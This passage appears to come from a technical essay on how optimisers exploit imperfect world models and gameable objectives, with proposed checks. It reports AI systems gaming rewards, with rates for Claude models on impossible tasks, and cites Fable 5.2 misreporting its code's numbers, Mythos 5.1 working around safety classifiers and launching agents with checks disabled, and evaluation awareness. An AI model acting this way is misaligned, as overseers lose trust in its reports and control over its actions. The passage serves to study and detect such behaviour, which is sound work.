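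In the third case, researchers were training agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalled that rewards were rising and training seemed to be going to plan. When the team looked at the behaviour, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they had control. The game's built-in AI, which was fairly competent, then took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the boundary rules to stop the built-in AI from taking over.

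### How far a small error can spread

The simulation lemma, a result in reinforcement learning theory, limits how wrong a model can be about a policy's value. It takes the model's largest error in a single step and the discount factor $\gamma$. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give both the original version and the tightest possible one. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the expected reward, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of the next-state probability that the model assigns to the wrong states. If $V$ is the policy's true value and $\hat V$ its value in the model, the original lemma states that

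$|V - \hat V| \le \dfrac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \dfrac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$,

and the tight version is

$|V - \hat V| \le \dfrac{1}{1-\gamma} - \dfrac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$.

Lobel and Parr write both in terms of $\epsilon_T$, the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. That sum is $2\delta$, so confusing $\epsilon_T$ with $\delta$ changes the probability term by a factor of two. The table is for the case where the model's rewards are exactly right.

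| Misplaced probability per step | $\gamma = 0.9$, original | $\gamma = 0.9$, tight | $\gamma = 0.99$, original | $\gamma = 0.99$, tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 3.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible value is 10, and an error of 1% per step can misstate the value by about 8% of that maximum. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible value is 100, and the same error can misstate the value by half of the maximum. The original bound can exceed the maximum because it lets errors accumulate without limit, even after the total misplaced probability passes 100%.

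Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to show that the tight bound is exact. In reality, the policy stays in the first state for ever and earns a reward of 1 at every step. The model wrongly includes a 1% chance per step of falling into the second state, which gives no reward and has no exit. A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect on the expected total as a 1% chance per step that the rewards stop. The model's error roughly doubles that chance, so the model estimates the policy's value at about half its true value.

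If an optimiser finds the best policy in the model, that policy's real loss compared with the best possible policy is at most twice the bound. With a 1% model error, the maximum loss is 1.7 out of 10 for a discount factor of 0.9. For a discount factor of 0.99, it is 99.5 out of 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. These are worst cases, and a model whose errors partly cancel will do better.

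The lemma is hard for designers to use because its error terms are the largest errors over all states and policies, including states for which nobody has data. It also assumes that the model and the real process have the same states. In the office, the same indoor temperature and heater setting lead to different results on sunny and cloudy days, so no single $\delta$ describes the error unless the states include sunshine.

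### When a model reverses the order of two policies

An optimiser only has to know which policy is better, so a model with poor estimates can still be good enough if it ranks policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds its definition on this idea. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ when the transition probabilities are $T$. Two transition models $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

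$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi')$ and $J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$.

If $T$ is the real office and $T'$ the learned model, steady heating from 6 a.m. and a late burst at full power could be such a pair of policies. The definition is modelled on the one Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022. They kept the transition probabilities fixed and compared two reward functions, $R$ and $R'$, which are hackable if $J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi')$ while $J_{R'}(\pi') > J_{R'}(\pi)$ for some policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$.

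A model is trivial on a set of policies if it gives them all the same value, and two models are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order. The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies to any set that contains some policy and every policy close enough to it. On such a set, any two models are exploitable unless one of them is trivial or the two are equivalent.

The proof is geometric and treats a policy as a list of action probabilities. Each model has a direction in which changing these probabilities improves the policy's value fastest. If the two models' directions differ for some policy in the set, some small change improves the value in one model and worsens it in the other. The policies before and after that change form a misranked pair. If the directions are the same for every policy in the set, the two values always rise and fall together, and the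 proof shows that the models must be equivalent. The same proof works for rewards, so it yields the result of Skalse and colleagues that hacking is unavoidable on large sets.

The theorem still holds if we consider only good policies, meaning those within some fixed distance of the best value, however small that distance is. It also holds for policies that are almost deterministic. However, it covers only finite numbers of states and actions. It also doesn't show how much the misranked policies differ, which could be by only a millionth of a point, or whether an optimiser would choose the wrong one.

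Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any reward function and any finite set of policies, there is another non-trivial reward function that is not equivalent to the first but never reverses its ranking of any two policies. The second function may, for example, treat two policies as equal when the first ranks one higher. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition to this theorem, that the policies' expected visits to each state and action must not all lie on one line. It then shows that the theorem has no counterpart for transition models, using an example with three policies. One earns the reward at every step, one never does and the third sometimes does. Every transition model ranks them in that order, so all models are equivalent on this set.

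Exploitation is impossible in this counterexample, which makes it less worrying. It shows that a general guarantee fails, but not that a short list of policies is dangerous. In practice, a short list is easier to check. If the simulation lemma limits the error in each policy's value to $B$, the model can't reverse the order of any two policies whose true values differ by more than $2B$.

The paper also proposes a more useful measure, which ignores small reversals. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if some pair of policies differs by more than $\varepsilon$ in each model, in opposite directions. With rewards between 0 and 1, this cannot happen as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no longer than

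$H = \dfrac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$.

If designers will tolerate a reversal worth one step's maximum reward, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the formula simplifies to $H = 1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. The safe horizon is then 11 steps for a 1% error, about 33 for 0.1% and 101 for 0.01%. Planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. For an office controller that acts every ten minutes, a model with a 1% error has a safe horizon of a little under two hours.

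### How recent world models handle failure

A world model is a learned model that predicts what a system will observe after each action, and many recent ones generate video. Robotics researchers use them to train and compare policies without wearing out real robots. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which trained inside its own world model and became the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft while learning only from recorded play. It outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent that had used 100 times as much data.

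Robot world models often predict success for actions that fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested released models on a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They took successful demonstrations, altered the actions partway through, for example by loosening the grip, and ran the altered actions to see which failed. On one group of tasks, a released model gave 79% of the 484 confirmed failures a value above 0.5, which the researchers counted as a prediction of success. A randomly chosen success received a higher value than a randomly chosen failure about half the time, which is what chance would produce.

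Xu and colleagues then trained the model further on the altered runs, both failures and successes. The share of failures with a value above 0.5 fell to 30%, and successes outscored failures 74% of the time, but the share of successes rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. Less optimism isn't enough if the model also fails to recognise successes. On a different group of tasks, the released model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99.7% of successes as failures.

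With the number of failures per task held equal, failures made by altering demonstrations produced an average gap of 0.124 between the values of successes and failures, compared with only 0.014 for failures from the robot policy's own runs. An altered demonstration shows what a different action would have done from the same starting point, which a separate failed run usually doesn't.

World models that predict success when a policy would fail also distort comparisons between policies. In *GroundedDream* (2026), uncorrected world models overestimated success most for the weakest policies, which made weak and strong policies look more alike. The paper notes that low error at each step doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, because a whole run either succeeds or fails. The baseline model in *DreamTrue* (2026) showed robots completing tasks after grasps that had actually failed. Further training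 reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

A model can predict how often a policy fails more accurately than how it fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared world models with a reference simulator across five robot policies. The best model's success rates correlated at 0.597 with the simulator's. Its correlation was 0.456 for planning failures and 0.348 for execution failures, such as dropping an object.

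A policy can fail even when its world model correctly predicts the bad outcome. *GreenWAM* (2026) examined 20 random failures of a robot policy that also predicts video of what its actions will do. In familiar scenes, the predictions were correct in 19 of the 20 cases, including the bad outcome, but the policy acted anyway. In altered scenes, 13 of 20 failures came from misperceiving the scene or predicting it wrongly. A better world model would help mostly with the failures in altered scenes.

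### What each remedy assumes about the missing variable

The usual remedies all reduce model exploitation, but they rely on different assumptions about the variable that the model lacks.

| Remedy | What it assumes about the missing variable | The office model without sunshine |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise uncertain predictions | It matters only where the model is visibly unsure | Helps if the few mornings at full power leave the model unsure |
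| Use an ensemble of models | The models will disagree about its effects | Fails if they all learned from the same sunny mornings |
| Keep simulated runs short | It has little effect over a few steps | Limits the error to what builds up in, say, half an hour |
| Randomise the simulator | Its effect lies within the range that designers vary | Works if they vary the heater's output by as much as the sun added |
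| Retrain on new real data | The new data record its effects | Works after some cloudy mornings at full power |
| Test in the real world | It is active during the test and somebody measures the result | Works on a cloudy morning |

A pessimistic optimiser maximises $\hat r - \lambda u$ instead of the predicted reward $\hat r$, where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. MOReL, a stricter method, treats any transition that is too uncertain as the end of the run and gives it a poor reward. Designers often estimate $u$ by training several models on the same data and measuring how much their predictions differ. This reveals gaps in the data fairly well. But if every model lacks the same variable, they may all make the same wrong prediction, and the penalty is then close to zero despite the error.

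In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to score how unreliable each predicted video clip was. They multiplied the reward by $1 - \alpha h$, where $h$ is that score and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. Average success on three groups of simulated tasks rose from 48.7% before training to 63.7%. The best $\alpha$ was 0.3 for two groups and 1 for the third, where prediction errors built up more. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the trade-off behind this choice: a strict threshold throws away useful simulated experience, while a loose one lets in states the model can't predict.

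The unreliability score came from comparing predicted clips with real ones on picture similarity, depth, motion and image quality, so it can miss an error that looks convincing. On a real robot, average success rose from 67.5% to 80%, but with only 40 trials per method, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Short simulated runs limit how far errors can accumulate, as the safe horizon suggests. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started some runs just before the critical moments of a task, often from states in which the current policy had failed. A real starting state already reflects variables the model lacks, even though the model can't predict how they will change. Short runs can't reveal harm that develops slowly, such as mould.

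Jiang and colleagues also retrained their world model. They built it from 1,500 real runs, trained the policy inside it, then collected 1,000 runs with the improved policy and used them to correct the model. Average success in simulation rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method that treated its world model as a fixed simulator reached 50.9% with the same amount of real data, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because the new method also had a better video model. On one real robot arm, success rose from 51.1% to 80.0% over 90 trials, a gain too large to attribute to chance.

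Retraining matters because the policy changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that only a changed policy visits. When Chen and colleagues reproduced the method of Jiang and colleagues without retraining the model, it averaged 60.9% on three groups of tasks, compared with 80.8% for the original. The reproduction also used a different training set-up, so the lack of retraining may explain only part of the gap.

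Simulator randomisation trains the policy on many versions of the model, with different friction, delays or heater output, so that a trick that depends on one exact value stops working. The temperature setting in the Doom experiment is a simple form of this. The weakness of randomisation is that designers have to choose what to vary. Varying the heater's output by 30% in either direction would probably protect the policy against the effect of sunshine, even if the designers didn't know about sunshine. But they would need to know about carbon dioxide to vary anything relevant to it.

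None of the first five remedies would stop the optimiser from closing the damper, because they protect only quantities that the model predicts and the objective includes.

### Comparing the model with reality

Designers should test the model on several policies, including weak ones, not just the one the optimiser chose. *PlayWorld* (2026) did this by running each policy 20 times on real robots and 50 times in the world model. The policies differed in design and training data, and their success rates ranged widely. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.88. A high correlation supports using the model to choose between policies of the same kind, but it doesn't show that the model stays accurate once an optimiser starts searching it for high scores.

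A practical check has four steps:

1. Run a range of policies in the model and in reality, including some that should fail. Compare the order of their scores as well as the scores themselves.
2. Save versions of the policy during training, and test several of them in reality. If the score in the model keeps rising while the real score stays level or falls, training has probably begun to exploit the model.
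3. Watch recordings of the highest-scoring runs, because the StarCraft agents' rewards looked normal.
4. Repeat the comparison after any substantial change to the policy, the model or the search.

The number of real trials limits what the check can show. Reliably distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 90% one takes about 200 trials of each policy. Twenty trials are enough to expose a failure like the one in Doom, but not to choose between two good policies.

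Failed predictions can also help identify the missing variable. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The agent writes its model of each game as a computer program, uses it to plan and tries the plan in the game. If a prediction fails, the agent stops, gathers related examples and rewrites the program.

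The agent also records what each action does to each type of object in each context. The method assumes that the games contain no randomness, so if the same action has different results in what looks like the same context, the model must be missing a distinction, and the agent runs experiments to find it. The method raised Claude Opus 4.8 from 1.5% to 78.4% and GPT-5.5 from 0.5% to 84.3% on a score that measures efficiency relative to human players. Removing the part that tracks these uncertain effects lowered the score by about 20 points.

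Engineers can apply the same idea to the office logs. They can group the records by heater power, damper position and indoor and outdoor temperature, then look for groups in which the rooms warmed at very different rates. Sensor noise explains some of the spread, but a large difference between mornings would suggest that sunshine was also warming the rooms. The method finds only variables that affect something in the logs, so it would miss carbon dioxide.

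## Checking the objective for proxies that can be gamed

Even a perfect model doesn't help if the objective rewards the wrong thing. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. Researchers usually call it reward hacking when the objective is a reward signal.

The office controller can set the brightness of its own display, which has been harmless so far because brightness doesn't affect the score. Suppose the designers add a complaint button to the touchscreen to measure comfort more directly, and penalise the controller for each complaint. The controller can now improve its score by dimming the display until nobody can find the button. Neither the model nor the objective includes whether staff are able to complain, and the new penalty rewards the controller for exploiting that omission. The theorem on unmentioned features describes an optimiser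 that reduces a variable to free a resource. Here the controller gains without freeing any resource, by making the complaint count a poor measure of comfort.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The popular version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. The basketball case below comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about systems that are part of the world they act on. The other three cases come from Manheim and Garrabrant.

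| Form | What goes wrong | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors | A team that picks basketball players by height alone gets some tall, poor players |
| Extremal | Selection reaches values at which the measure and the goal no longer go together | A gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for |
| Causal | Acting on the measure breaks its connection with the goal | A teacher raises the grades, and nobody has learned any more |
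| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims exploits the measure | In colonial India, people supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The dimmed display is a causal failure. The carbon dioxide penalty in the designers' earlier plan could fail in the extremal way if the sensor read 2,000 ppm at every higher concentration.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional form unavoidable because any inexact measure diverges from the goal at its highest values. *Embedded Agency* describes it as also the easiest form to correct, since ordinary statistics can estimate how much of a high score is error. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the relationship between the measure and the goal can change abruptly.

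### The optimiser's curse

The regressional form also explains why, when a model misjudged many equally good policies at random, the highest-scoring one looked better than it was. This effect is called the optimiser's curse. If the $n$ errors are independent and normal, the probability that all of them are below $t$ standard deviations is $\Phi(t)^n$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability for a single error. Setting this to one half gives the median error of the highest-scoring policy. With ten policies, $\Phi(t)$ must be 0.933, so $t$ is 1.50. With 1,000 policies, it must be 0.9993, so $t$ is 3.20. The mean errors are slightly higher, at 1.54 and 3.24 standard deviations.

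Options usually differ in quality as well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a true quality $X$ and an independent error $Z$, both normal. If the error averages zero, the expected quality of an option with score $\hat x$ is

$E[X \mid \hat x] = E[X] + (\hat x - E[X]) \times \dfrac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$.

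If quality and measurement error have equal variance, half of any measured lead over the average is expected to be real. Correcting for error can change which option wins only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose quality has a variance of 1. A heating schedule that scored 3 points above average in a one-day trial, with an error variance of 4, has an expected lead of 0.6. One that scored 1.5 points above average in a longer trial, with an error variance of 0.25, has an expected lead of 1.2 and is the better choice.

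When scoring errors are normally distributed, the quality of the top-scoring option keeps rising as the search widens, although more slowly than its score. It might not keep rising when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. For example, two scorers might judge options whose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The noisy scorer adds a normally distributed error, also with a standard deviation of 1, to every score. The buggy scorer is exactly right except that it adds a random bonus, typically hundreds of points, to one option in 1,000, regardless of quality.

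| Options searched | Average quality of the winner, noisy scorer | Average quality of the winner, buggy scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The buggy scorer does better than the other scorer in a small search. In a search of 1,000 options, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the bug, and the search will then pick that option regardless of its quality. With 10,000 options, the search does no better than choosing at random. Testing the scorer on 100 ordinary options would probably have found no errors.

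*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. It calls the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. Over-optimising the buggy scorer's score is useless, but it would be harmful if the bug mostly favoured bad options, as it might in a program that awards full marks whenever the tests crash.

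### A boat race and a dungeon

In the best-known case of specification gaming, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They used the game's score as the reward, expecting it to reflect progress in the race. As Dharna and colleagues recount, players also earn points by hitting targets along the course, which reappear after a while. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, timing each lap to hit three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. Dharna and colleagues think a slightly different layout would probably have prevented this, so reading the reward function alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

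The NetHack case, from 2024, involved a much more capable search. NetHack is a text-based dungeon game from 1987. Earlier methods often failed at one standard task, which is to reach a character called the Oracle between the fourth and ninth levels. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with an extra reward built from a language model's judgements of what looks like progress. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, which no earlier method had done.

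The researchers found from the recorded games that the agent never went down to the Oracle's level. It stayed on the first level, hunted for a monster called a yellow mould, killed it and ate it. In NetHack this causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen change appearance at random each turn. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. The success check recorded a win because it tested only whether an Oracle symbol was next to the player and omitted a relevant variable, whether the player was hallucinating.

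Replacing an automatic check with a human judge doesn't necessarily prevent gaming. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched video clips of a robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The trained hand placed itself between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth. Anyone checking an objective should therefore ask what the judge can observe and what else could produce the same observation.

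### How the true score rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation systematically in 2022, using language models from the GPT-3 series. Developers often train such models to score well on a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its scores the gold score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against the proxies either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$, which means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

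In both cases the gold score first rose with optimisation and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The gains in the gold score followed

$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d)$ and $R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$,

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and on the method. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so a proxy whose best results come at 100 answers would lose the whole gain only at around 5 million. Best-of-$n$ is thus a fairly forgiving method with a proxy of this kind. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

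The fall in the gold score matters more than the exact shape of the curve. If the errors had been normal and independent of quality, the gold score would have risen with the proxy score, so the experiment must have involved heavier-tailed errors or another form of Goodhart's law.

Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it did not over-optimise more, since the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. These models are old and small by today's standards, and the gold score came from a neural network, not from people.

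Dharna and colleagues report that Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward for positive sentiment, and the model steered every story it was given towards a wedding party. Christiano's explanation was that a weak sentiment predictor scores weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events.

### How often current language models do it

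Recent tests put models in situations where cheating is easy to recognise. Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview included coding problems and computer-use tasks that were impossible to pass legitimately. The figures in the first four rows below come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The last two rows come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which reports an independent test using one task that offers a forbidden shortcut.

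| Test | Model | Cheating rate | Rate with an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% when told not to hack |
| Impossible coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% when told not to hack |
| Impossible computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% when told not to hack |
| Impossible computer use | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% when told not to hack |
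| Forbidden shortcut | Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% when told it is a test |
| Forbidden shortcut | Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% when told it is a test |

Fable 5.2 cheats unusually often on the single shortcut task. Across peralice's whole benchmark, it cheated about 10% of the time, and nearly all of that cheating was in two environments. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

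Rates in ordinary use look far lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and sometimes launching other agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This is consistent with the higher rates in the table, because most everyday requests offer nothing to exploit and monitoring counts only what it detects. A designer who plans to use a model on hard tasks with automatic scoring should expect rates closer to those in the trap tests.

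The trap tests may understate the problem if models avoid traps because they recognise them. The drop from 34% to 7% suggests that Fable 5.2 does this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large this effect is. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The published results don't show in which direction the choices moved.

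### Does common sense close the loopholes?

A person told to win a boat race doesn't need a rule against circling in a lagoon. Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they might also follow such unstated constraints without being told. The opposing view is that a more competent system searches better and so finds loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

The table supports the optimists, since the newer and more capable model cheated less in every comparison. The effect of stating a rule's purpose also supports them. In a simulated airline test, Claude Opus 4.5 dealt with customers whose tickets did not allow flight changes. According to the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), it upgraded the cabin first, which the policy permitted, and then changed the flights. The behaviour disappeared once the policy stated that the intent was to prevent every route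 to a change, according to Anthropic's system card, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude Opus 4.5*.

The airline case also shows that common sense settles little by itself. The benchmark marked the upgrade as a failure. Anthropic described it as creative problem solving that customers value, while accepting that similar workarounds could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The model acted on a sensible idea of what the passenger wanted, but the airline wanted something else and the written policy didn't make that clear.

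The NetHack agent is the pessimists' clearest evidence. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without discovering the yellow mould, and Klissarov's team suspected that the language model's guidance had made the search strong enough to reach rarer parts of the game. Dharna and colleagues conclude from this and similar cases that large pretrained models "supercharge" the old failures. In one of these cases, a language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first began adding comments to trivial code claiming that it required advanced skills, and the second labelled the puzzles accordingly. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeller the code without the comments.

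*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues the same side in general terms. Any practical reward compresses many human concerns into one number, so good and bad answers can receive the same score, and a stronger optimiser is better at finding the bad ones that are easier to produce. The paper applies this argument to each common source of rewards. Human raters favour a confident tone and neat formatting. An AI judge's blind spots carry over into the rewards it gives. Automatic checks of mathematics and code test only the final answer, not how the model reached it. The argument explains why no source of reward is safe, but it is a hypothesis about the trend, not a measurement of it.

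A 2022 Minecraft experiment complicates both positions. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to imitate a huge collection of human gameplay videos, then rewarded it for obtaining items. A glitch in the game let a player make a useless item appear in the inventory without crafting it, and the reward function counted that item. The agent trained on the full collection used the glitch and never learned to make a pickaxe. A version trained only on the first few minutes of human games didn't use the glitch, apparently because it already had a strong habit of crafting the basic tools properly. The protection came from practice at the particular task rather than broader knowledge of the game.

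Peralice judges that the large improvement shown by the falling rates is confined to recognisable traps, and that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. In the few runs that the grader flagged as cheating, Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code, in ways that changed what the solution did. Its explanations were so convincing that when peralice first skimmed these runs, the grader seemed to be wrong. On a separate programming task with a flawed scorer, the model tuned its solution to the test data and did much of the work outside the part that the scorer timed.

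Greater competence seems to widen the range of loopholes a system can find. Whether the system uses them depends on its training and on how clearly someone has stated the task's purpose. Anthropic tries to train its models not to game their tasks, so we can't conclude from the lower rates that common sense alone would have been enough. A sensible designer states the intent in writing, which takes little effort and often works, and then tests as though it had failed. Even when told not to hack, Mythos Preview cheated on a fifth of the impossible coding problems.

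### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

A flaw in the reward doesn't always lead to gaming. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient, the usual method for training language models by reward, which raises the probability of outputs that score above average. In the simplest version of their model, training changes an output's log-odds weight at the rate

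$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$,

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the average reward. An output that the model almost never produces has a tiny $\pi(y)$, so a wrong reward for it has almost no effect at first. An undeserved low reward also does little damage if it falls below the starting average, unless the output happens to be the best one.

Some scoring errors speed up learning. Suppose a mediocre answer has probability 0.30 and should receive a reward of 0.5, the best answer has probability 0.01 and should receive 1, and everything else should receive zero. The average reward is 0.16. With the correct rewards, the mediocre answer gains weight at a rate of 0.102 and the best answer at 0.0084, so training concentrates on the mediocre one. Shang and colleagues prove that training can then stall there for an arbitrarily long time. If the scorer wrongly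 gives the mediocre answer zero, the average drops to 0.01, the best answer gains weight at a rate of 0.0099, and the mediocre answer's weight falls. For the same reason, partial credit can slow a model's learning when the model is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, though experiments with real language models support the main ideas. Shang and colleagues built measures of reward-model quality that ignore harmless errors. These usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

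The guarantee about rare outputs also weakens with training. In the theorem, the initial probability below which an output counts as negligible shrinks exponentially as training goes on. The guarantee also does not apply to best-of-$n$, which selects a rare output with an inflated score whenever the samples include one, as with the buggy scorer above. A reward model that is safe for a short training run may therefore be unsafe for scoring outputs in a large search.

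A deeper objection is that a trained model need not pursue its reward at all. The training procedure uses reward to strengthen some behaviours over others. The finished model may have learned to write correct code, or to please users, without learning to seek a high score for its own sake. A loophole that never came up during training can't have shaped its behaviour. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 is compatible with this view, since it found that the model's workarounds served the user's task and not some independent goal.

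The objection is a good reason not to assume that every model trained on a flawed reward will look for flaws once it is deployed. It is much less useful to someone checking an objective, because training can reinforce behaviour that exploits a flaw even if the agent has no concept of a score. The CoastRunners agent learned to circle the lagoon because training reinforced circling. The objection doesn't apply at all to an optimiser that calculates the score of each option and takes the highest, as the office controller and best-of-$n$ do.

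### A procedure for checking an objective

Designers can check whether a score is being gamed by comparing it with a held-out measure as optimisation increases. The held-out measure should reflect what people want, play no part in the optimisation and be collected in a different way from the score. If the score is a count of complaints from office staff, somebody could walk round the office once a week and ask staff whether they are comfortable. Best-of-$n$ sampling allows a version of this test without any training. The designers generate 1,000 candidate schedules or answers, pick the top scorer from random groups of 10, from groups of 100 and from the full set, and have people rate the winners.

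If the ratings rise more slowly than the scores, ordinary measurement error may explain it, and the shrinkage formula gives a rough correction. If the ratings fall while the scores rise, the search has found something worse, and the designers should not use an optimiser that strong with this objective. If they pick the final version by its held-out rating, they should not quote that rating as its expected performance, because the optimiser's curse applies to that choice too.

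**Reviewers should read the highest-scoring outputs.** The 40% success rate did not reveal the NetHack loophole, which was obvious to anyone who watched the games. Reviewers should also compare what the system reports with what it did, since Fable 5.2's explanations concealed the cheating. They should read some ordinary outputs too, to learn what an honest score looks like.

When there are many runs, another language model can read them first. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) gives figures for a public collection of programming runs. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest runs, model judges caught 62% of the hacks when they could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when they could see only its actions. If 1% of 10,000 runs are hacks, judges that read the reasoning would catch 62 of the 100 and wrongly flag 495 honest runs, so about one flag in nine would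 be right. Belenky and colleagues also trained a much smaller network, which caught 83% on a cleaned version of the data at roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost, but only 9% when they removed the reasoning. The hacks in the collection came from agents that had been instructed to hack, so spontaneous ones may be harder to detect.

**One check is to set tasks that can be passed only by cheating.** The office's designers can simulate a January morning with the heater disconnected. Staff will be cold, so complaints should rise. If the complaint count stays near zero, the score no longer measures comfort. Similarly, testers can give a language model a program that cannot meet its tests and a clear way to report that the task is impossible.

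Each trap should run in three versions: the task alone, the task with its purpose stated, and the task with a note that it is a test. If stating the purpose greatly reduces cheating, better instructions will help. If the note greatly reduces cheating, the rate measured on the task alone may not carry over to real use. The number of traps also matters, because a system that cheats 5% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 58 independent traps without cheating on any of them.

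When a check reveals a loophole, the designers should repair the objective or the environment and run all three checks again. The StarCraft agents described earlier first learned to let enemy units regenerate their shields, because each new round of damage earned more reward. After the researchers fixed that, the agents found a second loophole, which was to leave the battle to the game's built-in AI.

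## Allowing for people and systems that react

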